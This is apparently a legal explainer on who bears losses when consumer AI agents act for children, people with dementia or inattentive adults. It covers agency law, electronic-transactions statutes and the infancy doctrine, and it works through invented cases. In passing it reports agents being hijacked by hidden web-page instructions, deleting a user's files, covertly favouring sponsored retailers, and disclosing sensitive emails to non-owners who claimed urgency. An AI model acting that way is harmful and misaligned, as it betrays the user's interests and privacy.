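# Who Answers for an AI Agent Whose User Cannot Supervise It

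## Which users cannot supervise an AI agent, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as buying, messaging or posting on a person's behalf. Besides recommending a hotel, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the hotel's website, fill in the form and pay. The user is the person the agent acts for. The provider is the company that offers and runs the agent, and the developer is the company that builds the underlying model or system. One company is often both, as OpenAI and Meta are for their own products.

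In law, an agent is a person with legal power to act for someone else, called the principal. For example, an auctioneer can be the agent of a client whose furniture he sells. Lawyers disagree about whether software can be an agent in this sense. Courts built the older rules mostly around a principal who could choose an agent, give instructions and notice when things went wrong. Many users of AI agents are too young or too ill to do that, and others don't check what the agent is doing.

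When an AI agent makes a bad deal or injures somebody, and its user cannot supervise it, someone has to bear the loss. In the United States, most of the rules for deciding who bears it are state law, so the answer can vary by state. Some of the rules also differ in England, Germany, France and the European Union.

### What consumer AI agents can do at the end of 2026

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything." According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects, and the user defines what it may do alone. In one of the modest everyday examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago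 now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Since December 2, a dot can also sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords. The user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Hidden instructions on web pages can hijack an agent, and OpenAI concedes that its defenses reduce the risk without removing it.

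Payment is more tightly controlled. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) described a way for dots to pay without seeing the user's card details. Every purchase goes through a security check, and the feature was at first available only to US subscribers to the Pro plan. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a method such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

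Meta's Muse, which launched in the United States on September 8, does much the same work. Meta says it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" on users' behalf (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It can also order groceries or call customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). Muse pays with a single-use card number. Some purchases come with protection for lost or damaged goods and a return guarantee, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

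How often a person must approve an agent's actions depends on the settings. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel that allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one task, one service or a period of time. For apps connected to ChatGPT in general, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions." OpenAI labels the latter as elevated risk and does not offer it as an account-wide default.

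OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Nearly 100 million people were paying for it by the end of the third quarter, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Only some paid plans include dots, so 100 million is more of an upper limit than an estimate of how many people have one. Muse has a free tier that Meta expects to be enough for most users, so its price keeps few adults from using it.

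OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* limits dots on personal plans to users aged 18 and older, and Meta sets the same age for Muse. Teenagers who say they are between 13 and 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, are automatically given the restricted version of ChatGPT announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. They can still use a different OpenAI agent, ChatGPT Work. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can control whether this agent has access to the open internet, which is on by default, according to InternetUA's *Батьківський контроль у ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian guide to the settings. The link and the parents' controls end automatically when the child turns 18.

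### Three failures of supervision

To supervise an AI agent, a user has to understand what it is about to do and be willing and able to stop it. Children often cannot, and the law does not expect them to. In most US states, they do not have full legal capacity, the ability to make binding decisions, until they turn 18. A twelve-year-old has little sense of how much $1,400 is and no legal power to commit herself to spending it, though she may well use the software better than her parents do.

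Other users have capacity and lose it through dementia, a stroke or some other illness. They may give an AI agent sensible instructions while they are competent, but its standing permissions and access to their accounts remain after their judgment declines. Dementia has no clear starting date, and a person may manage money well one day and badly two days later. A human assistant would probably notice the change and call a relative. An age limit would not help, because knowing that a man is 78 doesn't tell a provider whether he can still follow his bank statement. Providers could conceivably estimate cognitive decline from conversations, much as OpenAI already estimates age, but they would sometimes be wrong, and many older users would resent the attempt.

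Some adults with full mental capacity tap "allow" without reading the approval prompt. Meta's executives told Axios that constant requests can lead people to approve by reflex, and Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site. Many of those prompts presumably deserved approval. Unlike a child or a person with dementia, an inattentive adult can seldom escape a contract by citing her state of mind.

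These failures can combine, as when a parent connects a credit card to a child's AI agent and never looks at it again. Even careful supervision has limits, because users cannot see everything that influences an agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent to favor retailers who share revenue with the developer, through instructions the user never sees. A user who read every approval prompt carefully would still not discover this.

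### Three kinds of loss, and the law that deals with them

An AI agent can make a bad deal for its user, such as an overpriced purchase or an unwanted booking. It can also injure its user in other ways. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. A more serious example would be an agent buying pills that react badly with the user's medicine. An agent can also injure an outsider, meaning a person who made no deal with it. Contract law mostly covers bad deals and tort law mostly covers injuries, and the two start from different questions.

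A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. If an AI agent orders a sofa and the order counts as the user's own, the user owes the seller (the counterparty) the price, however foolish the purchase was. To get out of the contract, the user needs a legally recognized reason, such as fraud, certain kinds of mistake, or lack of capacity. Lack of capacity usually makes a contract voidable, meaning it binds until the protected person cancels it. Contracts generally bind only the people who made them, so an outsider usually gains nothing from the user's agreement with the provider.

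Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on any agreement, such as car crashes, defamation and the sale of someone else's property. Someone who suffers a harm claims that another person is legally responsible for it and asks a court for money. Courts compensate physical injury and property damage more readily than lost income alone. This is a problem for victims of AI agents, because software that works through websites tends to cost people money without injuring them or damaging their property.

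Negligence is the most common way to get compensation in tort. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the harm. A defendant who tried hard but fell short of that standard can still lose. Negligence requires no intent to harm anyone, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it maintains that tort law has traditionally required a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful outcome. But the narrower worry behind its claim is sound. If an AI agent does something that nobody programmed or anticipated, the victim may struggle to identify a careless human decision that made the harm foreseeable.

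Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A person who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a visitor, however good the fence was. A similar rule applies to manufacturers when a product leaves the factory with a flaw that injures someone, even if they took every precaution. The victim still has to prove the harm and its cause and, in a product case, the defect.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed, because of the relationship between them. The usual example is an employer whose delivery driver runs a red light on the job. The employer pays even if it hired and trained the driver carefully, and the driver remains liable too. The doctrine presupposes a wrongdoer, but software is not a legal person that a victim can sue. Anyone who applies the doctrine to AI agents therefore has to explain whose wrong the user or the company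 is answering for.

### Three invented cases

The people and sums in the following three cases are invented. The facts stay the same under each legal rule so that readers can compare the results.

In Case A, 12-year-old Maya uses an AI agent that can charge a parent's card, and it buys $1,400 of concert tickets. While searching for tickets, the agent reloads a small seller's website so many times that real customers cannot get through. It buys nothing there, and the seller loses $8,000 in sales. OpenAI's and Meta's age limits should keep Maya out, so either a parent let her use an account or she got around the limit. Some rules depend on which happened, but the case does not specify.

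Case B is George, who is 78. While he was well, he set up an AI agent and connected it to his bank account. After he develops dementia, the agent spends $1,400 a month on supplements by bank debit for seven months, a total of $9,800. It also sells a boat for $6,000 to a buyer who doesn't know it belongs to George's brother. Nobody has asked a court to appoint a guardian, a person with power to make decisions for someone who lacks capacity. An approval step like the one in OpenAI's Wallet might have slowed the spending, but perhaps not by much, because a fingerprint scan confirms that George is holding the phone, and he may well approve every request.

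Case C is Dana, who is 40 and in good health. Dana approves every prompt without reading it. After showing each action on Dana's screen, the agent books a nonrefundable $3,200 trip, then posts a false review of a local builder, who loses $15,000 of work.

In both Maya's case and Dana's, the outsider loses about five times as much as the user's side. This matters because the protections now on the market are designed for buyers. A return guarantee might recover some of the money spent on tickets or supplements, but it doesn't help the small seller or the builder.

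### Who might answer

The user is the obvious person to hold liable, because the AI agent was acting for the user, who would have kept the benefit of a good bargain. But the law specifically protects Maya and George from their own decisions. Maya is probably also judgment-proof, meaning she lacks the money or insurance to pay the damages a court would award.

People then look to the family. Maya's parent supplied the card and perhaps the account. George's relatives supplied neither, and one of them is a victim. A court-appointed guardian could have closed George's account, but nobody had yet seen the need to appoint one.

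The provider runs the agent, writes the terms of service, can set spending limits and keep logs, and usually has money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that these companies manage their risk partly by disclaiming responsibility for users' deals with merchants, but that courts may refuse to enforce terms that make the user responsible for everything. The builder whom Dana's agent defamed never agreed to any terms.

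If another company built the model, that developer may also be answerable, but is harder to hold liable. The Regulatory Review reports that Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers who design and market AI agents "shadow principals." They have lasting influence over what the agent does but fit no category in existing agency law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that the gaps in liability are most serious for model developers.

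Counterparties can also lose money, even if no one sues them for wrongdoing. If George is allowed to cancel his orders, the supplement company has to refund goods it has already shipped. If the brother is allowed to take back his boat, the buyer loses $6,000 unless George repays it.

The last candidate is the victim, who bears the loss unless they can find somebody who is both legally responsible and able to pay. If the small ticket seller can find no such person, it bears the $8,000 loss itself.

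## Can an AI agent bind its user?

A seller who wants payment for Maya's tickets, George's supplements or Dana's trip has to show that somebody agreed to buy them. The AI agent placed the order, but it has no money and is not a legal person, so the seller will argue that the order counts as the user's own.

Lawyers have two main ways of making that argument. On the instrument view, an AI agent is a tool like a pen or a telephone, so its actions count as the user's. On the agency view, a court should borrow the rules that apply when one person acts for another, and ask what the user authorized. The two views usually lead to the same result when the user wanted the purchase. They can differ when the AI agent does something its user never approved, which is a particular danger for people who cannot supervise it.

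### What makes someone a legal agent

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of case law, although it is not a statute. Under § 1.01, an agency relationship exists only if the principal and the legal agent both assent to it, the legal agent acts on the principal's behalf, and the principal has the right to control the legal agent. The relationship does not require a written contract or payment.

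A legal agent can bind the principal to a contract if she has actual authority, meaning power that the principal has given her. Instructions are rarely complete, so actual authority includes whatever the legal agent reasonably understands the principal to want. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe an assistant whose boss tells her at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone. She spends $150 on FedEx, although the postal service would have cost $75. She probably had the authority, because the boss stressed the deadline and set no price limit.

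An AI agent acts on its user's behalf, and the user can instruct or disconnect it. But agency also requires assent, and software cannot assent to a relationship with anyone. The Restatement also reserves the roles of principal and agent for persons, meaning those who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Under the comment on § 1.04, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and is instead an instrumentality of the people who use it.

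Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the comment describes the position "at present" and argues that its drafters had simple, rule-following programs in mind. Powell wants the law to recognize autonomous systems as persons, at least for agency purposes. That would be a large step, and on its own it would not help a seller much. Companies are also legal persons, but they have assets that creditors can pursue, whereas an AI agent has none.

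The right of control raises a different difficulty for the users in the three cases. According to a comment on § 1.01, the principal must be able to judge the legal agent's work, give new instructions and end the arrangement at any time while it lasts. George had that ability when he set up his AI agent, but later lost it. Maya may never have had much of it. Dana has it but doesn't use it, which does not help her, because the test is whether the principal has a right to control the legal agent, not whether she uses it.

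### The AI agent as an instrument

Seng and Tan (2021) defend the instrument view in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. Their example, based on an illustration in the Restatement, is a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from the neighborhood store on credit. He owes the store for the beer even if the dog goes one day without being told to. He is using the dog to buy beer, and the dog is not his legal agent.

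Courts have recognized contracts made through machines for decades, and in the following three cases they did not have to ask whether the machine had authority. In 1933, an American court held that a coin-operated meter could sell gas to a customer with no human at work. In 1971, an English court held that the owner of a parking garage made contracts through its ticket machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program bought cryptocurrency at wildly wrong exchange rates because of a fault on the trading platform, and Singapore's Court of Appeal let the program's owner keep the gains.

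*Quoine* also shows a limit of the comparison between AI agents and older machines. To decide whether the program's owner had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. This made sense because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. But nobody writes out in advance what an AI agent will do when a user asks it to plan a vacation, so the programmer's knowledge would reveal little about a particular booking.

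An advantage of the instrument view is that nobody can use software as an excuse. Air Canada came close to trying this after its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. As Desai and Riedl recount, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

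*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that other courts need not follow, and it concerned bad information rather than an unwanted purchase. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website and could have tested it, whereas Dana did not build her AI agent and cannot inspect it. The tribunal's reasoning therefore seems easier to apply to a provider than to an ordinary user.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who favor treating software as a legal agent, think the instrument view is too hard on users. They distinguish three kinds of error, using the example of software that bids in an online auction. In a specification error, the user enters the wrong maximum bid. In an induction error, the software makes a contract the user would have objected to. In a malfunction error, the software fails to follow the user's rules. Chopra and White argue that the owner of a mere tool would bear the loss from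 all three, whereas agency law could shift some of it to the company that operates the software.

Seng and Tan reply that an eBay auction involves several tools, belonging to the seller, the bidder and eBay. Since eBay develops and operates all of them, they would make eBay bear the risk of malfunctions. This works less well when an AI agent books a trip on an airline's website, because the agent's provider does not run the website and may never have dealt with the airline. The airline will want Dana to pay now, regardless of who should reimburse her later.

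Another part of Seng and Tan's case is out of date. In 2021, they described AI systems as narrow programs that could not handle a wide variety of tasks, which is not a fair description of the personal agents that OpenAI and Meta now sell. But their legal conclusion does not depend on that description, because an AI agent, however capable, is not a legal person until the law makes it one.

### The case for borrowing agency rules

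A court can use agency rules as a model without treating software as a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether it has to report back, and whether it can pass some of the work to other agents. These are questions about authority, loyalty and delegation, which courts have used agency law to answer for centuries. They are hard even to raise under the instrument view, because a tool such as a pen has no authority to exceed.

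Agency law also offers a reason to hold users responsible. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through others while ensuring that they still bear the consequences. Desai and Riedl similarly argue that if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, sellers could never rely on an intermediary, and few people would deal with one.

But Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems to solve, rather than applying it directly to software, and they think online commerce already solves many of them. One problem is that a seller dealing with an intermediary wants to know who the buyer is and whether she can pay. If a legal agent hides the principal's existence, the law makes the agent personally liable on the contract, which gives the agent a reason to disclose it. Software cannot be liable, but the seller can check a card and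 a login in seconds. In their example, a historian named Marla forgets to set a price limit, and her AI agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

This is much less reassuring for the purchases in the three cases than for books priced at $24 million. Maya's $1,400, Dana's $3,200 and George's monthly $1,400 could all fit within an ordinary credit limit or bank balance, and verifying the card does not reveal that the user is twelve.

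Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think that agency law fits AI agents badly. One of their three reasons is that agency law assumes two parties, a principal and a legal agent. But the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the surrounding software and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and the user cannot see most of what the others have contributed.

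They also object that AI agents cannot fulfill a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite an experiment with 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another experiment, AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing information such as Social Security and bank account numbers, after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent. Finally, Cheong and colleagues argue that liability deters human agents because they can lose their assets, reputation or freedom, and an AI agent has none of these.

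These objections are convincing about the relationship between a user and an AI agent, but they are much weaker as reasons why a seller cannot hold the user to a deal. If a collector sends a lazy or disloyal buyer to an auction, he still has to pay for what she buys within her authority, because the auctioneer had no part in choosing her. He can then sue her for breaching her duties to him. Dana cannot sue software. She could only sue a company, most likely the provider, whose terms may disclaim responsibility for her purchases. This is a good reason to give her a claim against the provider, but it does little to justify leaving the airline unpaid.

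### Statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, addresses part of this problem. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under § 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions," in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a human.

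UETA defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means, such as a computer program, that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. The term is confusing because an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comments call it a tool of the person who uses it, so UETA essentially adopts the instrument view. But its drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts free to adapt the definition.

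UETA therefore defeats the argument that Dana has no contract because no human thought about the trip. But an order bearing her name isn't necessarily hers. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person," and the comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, giving the example of a computer that automatically orders stock when inventory runs low. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* includes the electronic agent in the statutory text.

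A user may deny that the order came from her AI agent. A Maryland statute on contracts for software and similar products, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, puts the burden of proof on the party who says the order was hers, so the seller would need evidence such as login records or the provider's logs of what the AI agent did.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract does not lose its effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The clause does not explain when an action is attributable to someone, so the answer has to come from other law, mostly state law. Both statutes also leave the rest of contract law unchanged, so a child who could cancel a paper contract can cancel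 an electronic one.

UETA gives individuals one way to cancel a mistaken order. Suppose a shopper wants one ticket but types 11, and the seller's website completes the sale without letting her correct the number. Under § 10 she can cancel if she promptly tells the seller, follows reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and has not benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

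The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that individuals may avoid transactions made by their own AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. But the rule's text covers only mistakes that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Maya makes such a mistake if she types 11 instead of 1 into a ticket website, but not if she asks for one ticket and her AI agent orders 11. She could argue that her tool's mistakes are her own, which has some logic on the instrument view, but the official comments limit the rule to human error. A seller could also argue that the summary many websites show before taking payment was enough of an opportunity to correct the order, even if only the AI agent saw it.

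International rules support the same conclusion. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) produced a convention on electronic communications that accepts contracts formed by automated systems. Seng and Tan quote the UNCITRAL secretariat's explanation that automatic messages come from the legal entity on whose behalf the system operates.

UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting goes further by attributing an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. It also bars the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This rule would not help Dana, since nothing about an ordinary booking would alert an airline. It might help George if the supplement company noticed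 what he was spending. But a model law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

### When the AI agent exceeds its authority

A human agent who exceeds her actual authority can still bind the principal through apparent authority. Under § 2.03 of the Restatement, a third party has to show that he reasonably believed the agent had authority and that this belief was traceable to something the principal said or did, which the Restatement calls a manifestation. Courts can apply this doctrine to AI agents only by analogy, because it is about people.

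The manifestation has to come from the principal. If Dana's AI agent emails a hotel to say that it has permission to book for her, the email alone doesn't prove it, just as a stranger's claim wouldn't. The hotel needs some indication of permission from Dana herself, and she may have only linked a card and an account.

Linking an account can be a manifestation of authority, because conduct can be one. A company that appoints a purchasing manager tells suppliers that she can buy things, even if it never speaks to them. But Dana linked her card in a settings menu that only the provider could see. The hotel learns of the link indirectly, when the AI agent presents a card number that works.

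That may be enough for the payment. The textbook chapter *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes how an accountant at the company of Allen Funt, creator of *Candid Camera*, embezzled money for years by writing checks to himself. The company sued its bank for negligence and lost, because the accountant had written authority to draw checks and had stayed within the agreed monetary limits. George's bank could make a similar argument about the debits from his account. A working card is weaker evidence about the purchase, since it shows the seller that the AI agent can pay but not what George wanted it to buy.

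Merchants may eventually have better evidence of what a user has authorized. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that let an AI agent tell a merchant the limits of its authority. If Dana approved a $500 limit and the hotel received it, the hotel has a manifestation from Dana herself and no reasonable basis for accepting a $3,200 booking.

Whether a seller can reasonably believe that an AI agent has authority depends mostly on how ordinary the transaction looks. Booking one vacation is unremarkable, but an order for 400 umbrellas to a private apartment should lead the seller to ask about it. A seller who hides instructions on its website to hijack visiting AI agents cannot claim to have reasonably believed that they had authority. If a stranger planted the instructions, the seller may be as innocent as the user, and apparent authority would then tend to favor the seller.

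The causal link is also a problem when the third party doesn't know that an AI agent is involved. When an agent fills in a web form with Dana's name, login and card, the hotel thinks it is dealing with Dana, so it has no belief about an agent's authority. The hotel would do better to rely on the instrument view and UETA's attribution rule. Apparent authority fits AI agents that identify themselves, such as one that telephones a furniture dealer and negotiates a price.

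A child or a person with dementia can link an account, but doing so may not bind them. Under § 3.04 of the Restatement, people who act through a legal agent have no more capacity than they would have in person, so Maya cannot expand her power to make contracts by having software shop for her.

The ticket seller may have a stronger claim against Maya's parent. According to Seng and Tan, the Restatement covers a parent who allows a child to buy things online. The child can bind the parent as the parent's legal agent, while the computer is only equipment. A parent who connected a card to Maya's AI agent is in a similar position, at least for the kinds of purchase the parent allowed. If Maya copied the number from a card in her parent's wallet, the parent has not indicated consent to any purchase.

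George set up his AI agent while he was well, and companies that deal with it may still be relying on what he did then. Whether his authorization survives dementia depends on the law of capacity. The boat is simpler in one respect, because it belongs to his brother and nothing George linked or approved counts as a manifestation by his brother.

### Estoppel and ratification

A person who never indicated that an AI agent had authority to act for her can still be prevented by estoppel from denying that authority. This applies if she carelessly caused a seller to believe the agent had authority, or knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The seller must also have changed position to its detriment. For example, if Maya's parent knows that a caterer is preparing party food ordered by Maya's AI agent, and says nothing, the caterer has a fair case. The case is much weaker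 if the caterer learns the truth before buying any ingredients, because it has lost little.

California blurs the line between estoppel and apparent authority. Its Civil Code, quoted by Vondran Legal, recognizes "ostensible authority" when a principal causes or allows someone to believe in an agent's authority, intentionally or "by want of ordinary care." That wording would help a seller suing a user for leaving an AI agent connected and unwatched.

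A principal who learns of an unauthorized deal and accepts it ratifies the deal, and is bound as if she had authorized it from the start. She can accept it in words or by conduct, such as wearing a coat or taking a trip the agent bought. She cannot keep a flight and reject a hotel if both were part of the same transaction.

To accept the deal, the user has to know the important facts. A user who sees "travel, $3,200" on a card statement may not realize the booking is nonrefundable, and a person with dementia may not understand the statement at all. But the Restatement protects only people who were unaware that they lacked the facts. Someone who knows she hasn't read the details and accepts the deal anyway takes the risk of what they contain. An inattentive user will often be in that position, though a court would still need some sign that she accepted the deal. A few days of silence before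 the statement arrives would not be enough.

### Dana's $3,200 trip

On the instrument view, Dana bought the trip. Her AI agent displayed the booking, she approved it, and the agent filled in the forms. She owes the $3,200. She could say she made a mistake, but contract law generally leaves the risk with a person who knows her information is limited and goes ahead anyway. The travel company had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. UETA's rule on input errors would not help her either, because she had a chance to stop the booking and tapped "approve."

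The agency view leads to the same result. A human assistant who showed Dana the booking and got a yes would have actual authority to make it, even if Dana was looking at something else when she answered. The seller would not need to rely on apparent authority, estoppel or ratification. Dana's best argument would be that the prompt was misleading, for instance because it left out that the trip was nonrefundable. That might reduce the authority she gave, and it would also give her a complaint against the provider if the provider designed the prompt.

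The two views lead to different results if the facts change. Suppose Dana had allowed all actions in advance, asked only for vacation ideas, and never saw the booking before it went through. On the instrument view, she probably still owes the $3,200, because she set the tool running and it made the booking. On the agency view, she gave no actual authority, since a sensible assistant who is asked for ideas does not spend $3,200 on a nonrefundable trip. The travel company would then have to argue apparent authority, which is awkward if it thought it was dealing with Dana herself. Estoppel would help the company only if it had lost something by relying on the booking, such as another customer for the room.

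If those arguments failed, a travel company that had dealt with a human assistant could sue the assistant for claiming authority she did not have, but it cannot sue software. Under the instrument view, then, Dana would have to seek her money from the provider, while under the agency view the travel company would have to do so. American courts seem likely to choose the instrument view for ordinary online purchases, because UETA already favors it and a seller cannot see what Dana told her AI agent. She may still have a right to dispute the card payment, but that is separate from whether she made the contract.

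## Does the deal stand if the user is a child or lacks capacity?

Dana owes the $3,200 for her trip partly because she is a healthy adult. If Maya or George had booked it, the travel company could prove that the agent had authority and still lose the money, because people without full capacity can often cancel their contracts. In the United States, a child can cancel almost any purchase, whatever the seller knew about her age. For an adult with dementia, the seller's knowledge matters much more. A seller that deals only with an AI agent knows less about the buyer, because it never sees or hears them.

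### Contracts made by children

Under the infancy doctrine, a person under 18 can make a contract but can usually cancel it too. *Capacity*, a Raritan Valley Community College textbook chapter on New Jersey law, explains that she needs no reason beyond her age. The right belongs only to her. According to *Minors*, a chapter of an old treatise, an adult who regrets a sale to a minor cannot use the buyer's age to get out of it.

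A minor can cancel by telling the seller or by doing something that makes her intention clear, such as sending the goods back. She can do this at any time before she turns 18 and for a reasonable period afterwards. If she keeps using the goods long after she turns 18, a court will probably find that she has ratified the contract. She has to cancel the whole contract, so Maya could not keep two good seats and return the rest of the order.

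The main exception is for necessaries, such as food, housing and medical care, but not concert tickets. A minor who buys necessaries owes their reasonable value, which may be less than the price she agreed to. Whether something is a necessary depends on the child's circumstances. A winter coat may be a necessary for a child who has none, but usually not for a child whose parents have just bought her one.

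States disagree about what a minor must give back. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), a minor had paid $1,100 toward a used Oldsmobile before its engine failed and vandals wrecked it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let him recover his money without paying for the damage. In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), Tennessee's Supreme Court held that a seller who had dealt fairly could deduct from the refund for the buyer's use of a pickup truck and its loss of value.

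In many states, a minor who lies about her age can still cancel, though she may have to compensate the seller for the deceit. According to UpCounsel's *Are Contracts with Minors Void or Voidable?*, some states limit the right to cancel after a misrepresentation. An AI agent makes it harder to say who lied. Suppose the ticket website asks the buyer to confirm that she is 18, and the AI agent ticks the box without asking Maya. Maya did not know about the false statement, and deceit normally requires knowledge. If she gave the provider a false birthday when she opened her account, she deceived the provider, but the ticket seller never saw that birthday.

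*The Infancy Defense in the Modern Contract Age* collects the arguments of the infancy doctrine's critics, who say that children often understand technology better than adults do and can use the doctrine to cheat honest businesses. The argument about technology is weak here, because Maya may be excellent with software and still have no idea how long it takes to earn $1,400. The argument about honest businesses is stronger than it used to be, because a box-office clerk could have looked at Maya and refused to sell, but the website could not see her.

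Under sections 106 to 110 of Germany's Civil Code, a purchase by a child aged seven to seventeen generally has no effect unless the parents approve it. One exception is a purchase the child pays for in full with money she was given for that purpose or to spend freely. Maya's $1,400 order would therefore fail without her having to cancel it, unless her parents approved it.

### Can a child act through an agent at all?

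American courts once gave a stricter answer. Clark, in *Appointment Of Agent*, part of an old handbook on contracts, reported that courts generally treated a minor's appointment of a legal agent as void, along with everything the agent then did. The law treats a void contract as if it never existed, so the minor cannot choose to keep it. But Clark noted that nearly all the cases concerned powers to sign a deed or to concede a lawsuit in the minor's name, which are much more dangerous to a child than an ordinary purchase.

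Under the simpler modern rule in § 3.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an individual can act as a principal if she "would have capacity if acting in person" when the agent acts. Maya's order is therefore a contract she can cancel.

The old rule survives in some places. The Montana Code Annotated's *Who may appoint an agent, who may be an agent* (2025) allows anyone with capacity to contract, "except a minor," to appoint an agent. If a Montana court applied this to software, Maya's order would arguably be void. That would rarely hurt her, but if the tickets had doubled in value, she could not force an unwilling seller to deliver them. On the instrument view, the statute would not apply, because she appointed no agent.

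The same Montana statute says that any person may be an agent, and § 3.05 of the Restatement is similar. So if Maya is buying tickets as her parent's legal agent, her age is not a reason to undo the purchase.

### The agreement with the provider

Maya's agreement with the provider is also a contract, so she can probably cancel it. She would then be free of any clause that disclaims the provider's responsibility for the AI agent's purchases or makes her pay for its mistakes, but she would also lose the provider's promises, including any return guarantee.

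Courts are reluctant to let a minor keep the benefits of a service while rejecting its terms. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), a federal court in Virginia held that high-school students who had used Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection service, could not escape its terms because of their age. A minor may also have to take her argument to an arbitrator. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl who had misstated her age to open a Snapchat account at eleven argued that she could cancel the agreement, including its arbitration clause. A federal appeals court held that an arbitrator had to decide that question.

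Removing a disclaimer only takes away one of the provider's defenses. Maya would still have to prove a claim, such as negligence. If her parent opened the account, the parent's agreement stands, subject to the ordinary limits on unfair terms.

George accepted the provider's terms while he was well, so his later dementia does not undo that agreement. But online companies often change their terms and treat continued use as acceptance. If the provider added a broader disclaimer after George lost capacity, he could challenge that change.

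The seller's terms may also be open to challenge, whatever the user's age or health. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, notes that courts usually enforce standard online terms because the buyer had an opportunity to read them. When an AI agent checks out alone, the user may not have had that opportunity. A court could therefore uphold George's purchase but refuse to enforce, for example, a clause denying him any refund.

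### Purchases on a parent's account

Most children who shop online use a parent's card. The leading American case on these purchases was brought under consumer protection law, which prohibits companies from treating customers unfairly. In July 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over games in its app store that let children buy imaginary items, such as a "boatload of doughnuts," with real money. In April 2016, Judge John Coughenour ruled that Amazon had unfairly billed account holders without their express informed consent.

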